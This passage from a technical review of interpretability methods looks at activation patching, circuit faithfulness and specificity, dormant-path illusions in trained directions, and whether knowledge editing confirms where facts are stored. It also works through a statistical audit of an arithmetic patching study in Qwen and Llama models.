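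They are much more worried about rephrasing. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost never between them. Wu and colleagues also took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The full model preferred a plural verb by 0.12 in probability, but with the borrowed circuit it preferred a singular one by 0.22. This is a single pair, but it shows that a circuit can have the opposite effect on another wording. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every way of expressing a task.

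This seems to conflict with the paraphrase overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. An average over many wordings can be stable even if the model handles each wording differently. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

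Circuits with low overlap may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed, but they worked on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Changing word frequency is a milder test than changing the sentence, so these findings don't contradict the result with the teachers and senators.

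Transfer is therefore a better test than overlap. To support a claim about a task, and not just one wording of it, an experimenter should choose the site on some templates and test it on others. A random split of the prompts doesn't test transfer to new templates, because it puts every template in both halves.

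## A worked audit: patches that restore arithmetic answers

In June 2026 Tai published a study of arithmetic that combines most of the safeguards described so far. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B reasoned step by step through grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Misleading text in the prompt then led them to wrong answers. The few-shot version used worked examples with wrong answers, the puzzle version used an unrelated puzzle to divert the model, and in a third version the user insisted on a wrong answer. Each combination of a model and a version is a cell. Tai included a problem in a cell only if the model solved it without the misleading text and failed it with the text.

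As the model produces the first token of its reply, the patch replaces one layer's output at the last position with the activation from the same step of the clean run. The model then writes the rest of its solution unpatched, with the misleading text still in the prompt. The patch succeeds if the final number is right.

### Choosing and freezing the layer

Tai tried clean patches at a range of layers, on 19 to 30 problems per cell, and picked the layer with the highest recovery. To see whether chance could produce such a peak, Tai shuffled the layer labels within each problem 5,000 times and recorded the gap between the best and worst layers. Tai also repeatedly split the problems in half, kept every layer that recovered at least 30 per cent on one half, and compared those layers with the rest on the other half.

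| Cell | Layer chosen | Best minus worst layer | p-value from shuffling | Kept layers minus the rest, on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-puzzle | 14 | 40 points | Below 0.001 | 17.7 points (4.0 to 34.6) |
| Qwen-puzzle | 26 | 57 points | Below 0.001 | 32.6 points (19.3 to 43.3) |
| Llama3-few-shot | 16 | 57 points | Below 0.001 | 45.1 points (30.2 to 60.3) |
| Qwen-few-shot | 16 | 32 points | 0.14 | 5.5 points (−9.2 to 20.0) |

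When the user insisted on a wrong answer, patching even the best layer restored the correct answer on only 20 per cent of problems in Qwen and 10 per cent in Llama3, so the audit covers the other four model-condition pairs. Qwen-few-shot failed both checks, and Tai treats it as exploratory.

The evidence is better for a region of layers than for any one layer. In Llama3-few-shot, the best layer on one half of the problems was never the best on the other half. In Qwen-puzzle, the peak was at layer 18, 20 or 26, depending on the random seed. The audit can still proceed, because it only requires that the layer was chosen before the controls were run.

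Tai then kept each selected layer fixed and tested four sources on 100 problems in each of three cells, and on only 22 in Qwen-few-shot. The random source had the same standard deviation as the clean activation, and the other-layer source came from the clean run at half the layer number. Tai states that the audit problems were separate from the selection problems only for the two puzzle cells. In Qwen-puzzle, clean recovery fell from 60 per cent during selection to 40 per cent in the audit, as often happens when a peak found by search is retested.

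### Recovery rates and contrasts

| Cell | Problems | Random seeds | Clean | Random | Zero | Other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-puzzle | 100 | 3 | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen-puzzle | 100 | 1 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-few-shot | 100 | 1 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen-few-shot, smaller run | 15 | 3 | 47% | 69% | 60% | 40% |

The contrasts below are in percentage points. For Qwen-few-shot, the intervals come from Tai's paired bootstrap on all 22 problems. For the other cells, they are approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the recovery rates as if each source had a separate set of problems. Pairing would usually narrow them, but they lead to the same labels as Tai's paired analysis.

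| Cell | Clean minus random | Clean minus zero | Clean minus other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-puzzle | 2.7 (−11 to 16) | 14 (1 to 27) | −5 (−19 to 9) |
| Qwen-puzzle | −2 (−16 to 12) | 20 (8 to 32) | 15 (2 to 28) |
| Llama3-few-shot | 18 (5 to 31) | 18 (5 to 31) | 58 (47 to 69) |
| Qwen-few-shot | 3.0 (−18.2 to 27.3) | 4.5 (−18.2 to 22.7) | 31.8 (13.6 to 50.0) |

### What the labels mean

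Tai turns each interval into a label, using a margin of 25 points:

| Label | Rule | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-light | The interval for clean minus random ends at or below 25 | Both puzzle cells |
| Strong positive advantage | That interval starts at or above 25 | None |
| Moderate positive advantage | That interval starts above 0 and includes 25 | Llama3-few-shot |
| Moderate magnitude | The interval for clean minus zero starts above 0 but below 25 | Both puzzle cells, Llama3-few-shot |
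| Layer-sensitive | The interval for clean minus other layer starts above 0 | All except Llama3-puzzle |
| Exploratory non-separation | The layer failed its held-out check, or there are too few problems | Qwen-few-shot |

If none of the first three rules applies and the cell isn't exploratory, the comparison with random numbers is unresolved.

The name "identity-light" implies that the content of the clean activation hardly matters, which is much more than the rule establishes. The rule takes priority over the other labels, so a cell with a contrast of 15 points and an interval of 6 to 24 would be identity-light even though the clean source clearly worked better. The rule also has no lower limit, so a site where random numbers beat the clean activation by 40 points would get the same label.

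The magnitude label is based on a comparison with zeros, which differ from a clean activation in everything, including size. Comparing random numbers with zeros better tests whether size matters. In Qwen-puzzle, random numbers recovered 22 points more than zeros, which supports the label. In Llama3-few-shot, both recovered 52 per cent, so there is no evidence that an activation of normal size was needed.

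The layer label has a similar problem. In Llama3-few-shot, the clean activation beat the other-layer activation by 58 points, but random numbers also beat the other-layer activation, by 40 points. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the other-layer activation doing worse than noise. It also did worse than noise in Qwen-puzzle, by 17 points. One possible reason is that a realistic activation from an earlier layer lets the model continue normally and process the misleading text again, whereas noise disrupts that processing.

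### One activation for every problem

Tai also ran donor checks, mainly in Qwen-puzzle. At layer 26, a clean activation from another problem restored the right answer on 43 per cent of 30 problems, compared with 60 per cent for the problem's own activation. Tai then took a single clean activation from one donor problem and used it on 31 others:

| Source | Problems recovered, of 31 | Rate and 95% Wilson interval |
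|---|---|---|
| The problem's own clean activation | 19 | 61% (44 to 76) |
| One fixed donor activation | 17 | 55% (38 to 71) |
| Random numbers | 12 | 39% (24 to 56) |
| Zeros | 5 | 16% (7 to 33) |

One fixed activation can't contain the separate answers to all these problems, so the patched model must have computed each restored answer from that problem's prompt. These results can't show whether the donor activation supplies something that clean runs share or is just realistic.

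Thirty-one problems are too few to show that the donor and the problem's own activation are equivalent, since the difference of about 6 points has an approximate interval of −18 to 31. They are also too few to show whether the donor restores more answers than random numbers do, since the interval for that difference is about −8 to 41.

A check for damage separates the donor from noise more clearly than recovery rates do. Tai applied the same patches to 20 prompts without misleading text, all of which the model had answered correctly. In Llama3-puzzle, the fixed donor spoiled none of the answers, random numbers spoiled 7, and zeros spoiled 11. In Qwen-puzzle, the counts were 3, 7 and 9. The problem's own activation spoiled none in either cell, as expected, because that patch changes nothing. A clean activation from the wrong problem therefore disturbs Llama3 much less than noise does.

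### How much the margin and the guarantee allow

A margin of 25 points would allow up to 56 per cent of the clean patch's recovery in Llama3-puzzle, and 63 per cent in Qwen-puzzle, to depend on the clean content. Tai reports how the labels change with the margin, and the puzzle label becomes unresolved at 10 points. The approximate intervals above also extend past 10 points in both puzzle cells. If the true contrast in Llama3-puzzle is 2.7 points, an experiment would need roughly 720 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an advantage of 10 points.

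Tai proves that the procedure mislabels a cell with probability at most 20 per cent. This limit covers errors in choosing the layer and errors in the audit. Tai's sample-size calculation allows 15 per cent for the audit, which is 5 per cent for each of three contrasts, so each contrast gets an ordinary 95 per cent interval.

The limit on wrong labels applies to each cell separately, so for three cells the guarantee allows up to a 60 per cent chance of at least one wrong label. The real risk may be much lower, but the guarantee gives little protection to a reader who treats the labels as one finding. The proof also requires that selection and audit use different problems. A label counts as wrong only if the contrast lies on the wrong side of a threshold, so a label can be right even if the usual explanation of it is mistaken.

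According to Tai, the number of problems that is always enough to place a contrast on the correct side of the margin is

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the audit's share of the error budget and $\Delta$ is the distance between the contrast and the margin. With $\alpha = 0.15$, Llama3-puzzle is about 22 points from the margin and needs 107 problems. Llama3-few-shot is only 7 points away and needs about 1,060. The formula is conservative, but it shows that 100 problems can't settle whether the advantage in Llama3-few-shot exceeds 25 points.

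### Admitting only the problems that failed

Every problem in the audit is one that the unpatched model got wrong, so the recovery rate without a patch is zero by construction, and a patch can only raise it. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts with misleading text, a model gets 60 wrong and 40 right. A meaningless disturbance corrects 12 of the wrong answers and spoils 12 of the right ones. Accuracy is still 40 per cent, but a study that includes only the 60 failures will report 20 per cent recovery.

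*Refining Over Resampling* deals with this when it tracks how answers change as a model revises them. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \rho_{\text{rec}} - \rho_{\text{reg}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{rec}}$ is the share of all questions that go from wrong to right and $\rho_{\text{reg}}$ is the share that go from right to wrong. Tai's audit measures recovery only among failures and leaves out the second term.

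Meaningless changes to a prompt flip answers in both directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before exam questions. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved by 4.3 points on average, after a correction for sampling noise. Some answers flip even when the model and prompt stay the same. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran an unaltered model twice on 200 maths problems, taking the most probable token at each step. Six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, mainly because the server processed requests in different batches. On a larger set of borderline problems, 18.9 per cent of the verdicts changed.

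Tai's patch acts while the model chooses its first token, and a different first token can be enough to correct a wrong answer. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) examines 100 GSM8K questions on which the most probable first token led to a wrong answer. Starting from the second most probable token gave the right answer on 8 of them, the fifth on 23 and the tenth on 44. Those prompts contained no misleading text, so the rates may not apply to Tai's cells, but they show how often changing the first token can correct an answer without any inserted content.

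Tai's damage check gives a rough idea of how much the missing term could matter. In one sample for Llama3-puzzle, the model solved 30 problems without the misleading text. The text made it fail 20 of them, and it still solved the other 10. Random numbers restored 5 of the 20 failures. If they also spoiled right answers at the 35 per cent rate measured on clean prompts, they would lose 3.5 of the other 10. The net gain would be 1.5 problems out of 30, or 5 percentage points, although the recovery rate was 25 per cent. Zeros would reduce the number of right answers overall.

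The admission rule doesn't by itself favour the clean source over the random one, because both are tested on the same failed problems. Their recovery rates on those problems can therefore still be compared fairly. However, the rule inflates the apparent success of each patch taken alone, and it hides any difference in the damage the sources do.

Selecting problems by the success of the clean patch is worse, because it biases the contrast. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations from step-by-step solutions into runs that had to answer directly. When they replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7 per cent of the patches worked. They conclude that the content of the activations mattered. But the real activations succeeded on all these cases by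 definition. Overall, in Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded only 18 to 33 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. Random vectors that succeeded just as often overall, but on unrelated cases, could also have scored about 20 per cent here.

A study can avoid both problems by keeping every case. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed one direction from a model's activations in 59 code-analysis tasks and counted every verdict that changed, whichever way it changed. Two runs without the intervention gave identical text. Removing the chosen direction changed 15 verdicts, compared with between 5 and 11 for each of five random directions.

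Another option is to patch in both directions. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), activations averaged from correct runs could not repair sign errors in algebra, but activations averaged from runs with errors could corrupt right answers in some models. For Tai's cells, this would mean patching an activation from a misleading run into a clean one and checking whether the model gives the suggested wrong answer.

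Failed cases can still be informative if a control measures the floor on the same cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports an intervention at the first token that gave a fully correct answer on 20.7 to 37.1 per cent of failures. The masking step without the edit that supplied the answer did so on 1.5 to 5.0 per cent. In Tai's audit, the random source is the control, and its floor is 42 to 52 per cent in the cells with 100 problems. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) adds a patch to unrelated words in the prompt, which would show whether overwriting some other position works as well.

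### What each cell supports

The evidence is strongest for Llama3-puzzle, which was tested on 100 problems with three random seeds. These results support the conclusion that overwriting layer 14 at the first token often restores the right answer after this kind of misleading text, and that the clean activation's advantage over random numbers is below 25 points. In an earlier run on 60 problems, random numbers did 8.3 points better than the clean source (paired interval −5.0 to 21.7), which is consistent with that bound. The data don't show that the two sources are equivalent within a strict margin, or that layer 14 carries no relevant information. The audit also can't establish whether the misleading run's own activation carries the wrong answer or the error is just easy to disrupt.

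Qwen-puzzle has the same identity label with weaker support, because it rests on one random seed. In the sample of 20 problems that Tai used to check for damage, the clean patch at the same layer restored only 1 answer. If the true rate were 40 per cent, a result that low would occur about once in 2,000 samples, so the runs probably differed by more than chance. A reader may conclude that one draw of random numbers did about as well in the audit as the clean source, and clearly better than zeros. The same patch also recovered 26 per cent of 50 problems from the harder MATH-500 collection. This shows that the intervention works beyond GSM8K, but not that any content carries over.

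Llama3-few-shot is the only cell with a detected advantage for clean patches over random numbers, and random numbers alone account for 52 of its 70 points. The remaining 18 points could come from damage done by the random numbers. If overwriting alone restored 70 per cent of answers, random numbers would have to spoil 26 per cent of those to explain the whole gap. They spoiled 35 per cent of right answers in both puzzle cells.

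The random result is also unstable. In an earlier run on 30 problems, random numbers recovered only 23 per cent, and the clean advantage was 40 points (16.7 to 60.0). If the underlying rate were the same in both runs, a gap as large as the one between 23 and 52 per cent would rarely occur by chance (p is about 0.006). The result may depend heavily on the particular random draw, so the cell needs more seeds. Tai calls the cell a single-seed candidate in the summary of results but a "content mediator" in the discussion, which overstates the evidence.

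Some evidence suggests that the content of the clean activation matters. On eight problems, Tai compared the logits of the right answer and the misleading one at the point where the model states its answer. Patching in the clean activation reversed the model's preference on seven problems, while zeros reversed it on one and random numbers on none. This shows that the clean activation outperformed the controls tested, but not that layer 16 carries the answer. The donor checks covered only the puzzle prompts, so we don't know whether another problem's activation would work as well here. For comparison, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a patch that made a model use a particular rhyme in up to 96 per cent of runs, while zeros and activations from other prompts almost never did.

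The Qwen-few-shot results show very little about how clean and random sources compare. The interval on their difference runs from −18.2 to 27.3, so even an advantage larger than the 25-point margin is possible. In a test of six layers on 15 problems, patching in random numbers recovered at least as many answers as patching in clean activations at every layer. This is no evidence that the clean content is needed, but the sample is too small to rule it out, and the layer itself failed the held-out check.

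## From a specific effect to a faithful account of the mechanism

Suppose that restoring one attention head's clean output works better than patching in random numbers, zeros or activations from the wrong donor prompts, and that the result holds on new prompts with narrow confidence intervals. The experimenter can conclude that something in that output affects the answer on prompts of this kind. This doesn't yet show that the model computes the answer in that head. The residual stream at the last token after the last layer would pass the same tests, because it already contains the finished answer.

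The stronger claim has to meet further requirements:

| Requirement | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Necessity as well as sufficiency | The model does just as well without the site |
| Specificity to the task | Removing the site harms unrelated tasks just as much |
| A natural route | The patch works through a path that ordinary inputs don't use |
| Stability | Another wording or another sample points to a different site |
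| Prediction | Another kind of intervention at the site doesn't do what the explanation implies |

The final residual stream is both necessary and sufficient, but it isn't specific, because every task depends on it.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Most behaviours involve several components, so researchers usually test a whole circuit. They keep the circuit's activations, replace everything else, and check how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

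$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. This works like the recovery score, so 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. Leaving them out is useful for finding the parts that help, but it makes the circuit a less accurate description of what the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate two scores from circuits of many sizes: the average of $f$ and the average distance between $f$ and 1. If one method's circuits score 1.2 at every size and another's score 0.9, the first method's circuits perform better (1.2 against 0.9) but match the model less closely (a distance of 0.2 against 0.1).

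Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit has left something out. Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness in their 2022 study of GPT-2 small. A circuit $C$ is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components, removing $K$ has nearly the same result in the circuit as in the full model $M$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. Take a head and a backup that can each supply a score of 4, and a circuit that contains only the head. The circuit scores 4, the same as the model, so its faithfulness is 1. But removing the head reduces the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's at 4. The circuit is faithful and badly incomplete. In practice nobody can test every subset, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, so researchers test a selection.

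### When every part suffices and none is necessary

A restoring patch and an ablation can disagree even in a model with no backups and no self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which each part $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to a score, and the sign of the score decides between answers A and B. With $a$ as the clean input and $a'$ as the corrupted one, the two interventions on the corrupted run change the score by

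$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(a) - \alpha_i(a')] \qquad \text{deleting: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(a')$$

Patching measures how much the part's contribution differs between the two inputs, while deleting the part measures how large its contribution is on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Khemais constructs an example that works for any number of parts from two upwards. With two parts, the scores are as follows (the last two rows are worked out from the same values):

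| Run | Part 1 | Part 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Corrupted | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Corrupted, part 1 patched from the clean run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Corrupted, part 1 deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Clean, part 1 deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Clean, part 1 patched from the corrupted run | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |

Patching either part into the corrupted run changes the answer, but deleting either part changes nothing in either run. An experimenter would therefore judge each part decisive or dispensable depending on whether they only patched or only deleted.

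This disagreement arises from measuring the sign instead of the score, and from deleting components instead of inserting their values from the other run. When we measure the score, putting the clean value into the corrupted run adds 1.5 points and putting the corrupted value into the clean run subtracts 1.5, so the interaction is zero. Deletion inserts 0 instead, which changes the score by a different amount. Deleting both components gives a score of 0 in both runs, which shows that together they account for the whole decision. A test of necessity should therefore include groups of components and report the underlying scores.

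The effects of real components don't simply add up. Khemais compared the idealised model's predictions with the results of 39 ablations in small trained transformers, and found that the predictions got worse as the interaction between components grew (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold that had cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

### Circuits that matter for every task

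A circuit can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. On each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10 per cent. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts from every task.

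Let $\Delta_{A,B}$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_{A,A} - \text{the average of } \Delta_{A,B} \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

A gap near zero means another task's circuit does about as much harm as the task's own circuit. The researchers also repeated the study with circuits made of single MLP neurons and with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP passes a share of the output's score back from layer to layer.

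| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

On most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks did clearly more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, although the difference was small for Boolean logic. These circuits therefore pass the usual test of necessity but still fail the test of specificity. The random sets come from outside the circuit, so they leave out the components that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the start-of-text marker.

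The scoring method also affected circuit membership more than the task did. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing one usually harms its own task far more than the others, so it contains something specific to that task. But few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, and those that do make up only about 4 per cent of what the method finds on any single prompt. Removing a circuit can therefore damage a task even if the circuit doesn't describe how the model performs it. The indirect-object task is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

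Discarding the shared components left a specific circuit only for addition, where disabling the unshared components removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, disabling the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Despite these results, whole components may still contain task-specific computation. An MLP block may combine general processing with something only one task uses, and zero ablation removes both. Replacing the block's output with its output on a minimally changed prompt would test specificity more fairly. A gap near zero can also occur because both ablations reduce accuracy to chance, so a paper should report the two drops as well as the gap. But a claim that a head or block is "the addition circuit" needs at least one comparison with an unrelated task. Showing that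 ablating it has a larger effect than ablating a random set of components doesn't meet that requirement.

### Patches that open a dormant path

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation, because one fact may occupy only a small part of what a component outputs. With $v$ as a direction of length 1, $h$ as the activation to copy from and $h'$ as the one to change, the patched activation is

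$$h' + \big[(v \cdot h) - (v \cdot h')\big]\,v$$

The patch leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed through a hidden pathway, which they call dormant.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output by multiplying the units by 0, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The output is always $x$. The third unit carries the number. The first also varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

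| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch reads the difference between the inputs from unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, and writes part of that difference into unit 2, which does. The output is exactly right, although unit 3 still holds the old value.

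Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. To find where the model represents which of the two names comes first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the heads that send this information and the heads that use it but plays a negligible part in the published circuit. They scored each patch by how far it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100 per cent means the preference is gone, and a higher score means it is reversed.

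| What they patched | Reduction in the preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction left after the same kind of check | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Removing the trained direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, as expected if the direction worked through a dormant path. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

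Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that natural activations usually vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that includes some of those dimensions may still be a sound description. They also calculate that the test would reject unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

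That calculation fails as a counterexample because the vector has a length of about 0.45 and the reply uses it without rescaling. Patching along the whole line it defines, which is how Makelov and colleagues describe their test, sets the units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and gives an output of 5. So unit 3 passes, but the diagonal direction does too, because this network's output depends only on position along one line through the hidden space. The toy network can show how a dormant path works, but it can't be used to judge the test.

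The reply's point about GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the trained MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of them right. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

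The −8 per cent result is more informative about localisation than either argument. Copying everything the MLP computed on the other prompt, including its value along the trained direction, didn't transfer the order of the names. This layer therefore doesn't normally contribute the 46.7 per cent effect, whatever one calls it.

### Trained directions that exceed the whole

The residual-stream direction was supposed to be the faithful example, but at 140.7 per cent it had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, which contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, published in November, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to each direction. For small changes,

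$$\text{whole activation: } w \cdot \Delta \qquad \text{one direction } d\text{: } (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the activation into orthogonal directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is opposite in sign.

Take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. The most effective single direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ and changes it by 1.207, while the direction at right angles to it contributes −0.207. The better score doesn't come from isolating the information more cleanly, because the direction of $\Delta$ itself gives exactly 1. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the output doesn't respond to $\Delta$ at all, yet the halfway direction still gives 0.5. This is the dormant path again.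 In general the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

For the toy network above, the formula gives 8.3. A direction trained only to raise the output could move it from 1 to about 9.3, although an input of 5 never produces more than 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, starting with the final residual stream, where copying the whole activation produces exactly the total effect. DAS with its usual training objective, which rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, produced an effect larger than the total in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. For each model, the median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times the total. When they kept the same starting directions and changed only the objective, training the directions to match the total effect, the result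 was typically within about 3 per cent of it. The size of a trained effect therefore depends heavily on the training objective. The close match doesn't make the second direction more faithful, because it was trained to produce that number.

In six smaller models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The excess was often small, with a median of 0.14 times the total effect, but it could change where a behaviour appeared to happen. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 per cent of the total effect, while copying only the trained direction produced 86 per cent. At 4,300 sites, the trained direction had an effect but the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when patched together with another part of the sentence.

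Much of the excess came from a change in attention. A trained direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token than they would in either natural run. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed 58 per cent of the excess, but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole-activation patches.

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal this problem, because the trained direction shifts new prompts in the same way as old ones. The remedy is to patch the whole site as well and report both effects. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole site, the experimenter needs separate evidence that the model uses the direction. This comparison can cast doubt on a direction the model does use, because a site might contain two real signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two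 communicating components would need such a pair. Ordinary patches of a whole head or layer involve no training, so they aren't inflated in this way.

### Does editing confirm a location?

If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's lost probability each layer's MLP restored. They then edited one layer at a time with ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues had introduced alongside causal tracing, and measured how far the model switched to a new, false answer.

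| Used to predict the success of an edit | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

There was little variation for tracing to predict here, because the average edit scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most for an edit designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise on the subject's name.

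They conclude that tracing tests where the model carries information during a run, while editing tests where new information can override it. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the mismatch. A ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction in an MLP, so it can work through a dormant path in a layer that never held the fact.

Later work suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence for a location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick out 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit worked far better on these heads than on random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of retraining the whole model. Five of 24 single heads picked at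 random were as effective on their own. A trained edit can itself produce the behaviour, much as a trained direction can produce its own effect, so it will succeed at many sites.

Edits can still provide evidence for an explanation when it predicts something more specific than that the edit will work. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) restricted their edits to components that look up facts about a subject. These edits held up better under changes in question format than edits at sites chosen by other methods, and the model relearned the lost facts less easily. Both results are roughly what we would expect if the edits changed the stored facts rather than blocking one way of expressing them.

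Later work also supports the broad region that tracing identifies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both kinds, tracing and editing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

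A claim that names a single layer is usually too precise. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which tracing places the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layers 12 and 20 for two other wordings. This is only one fact, but circuits are unstable in the same way when the prompts change.

### A favourable case in Pythia-410M

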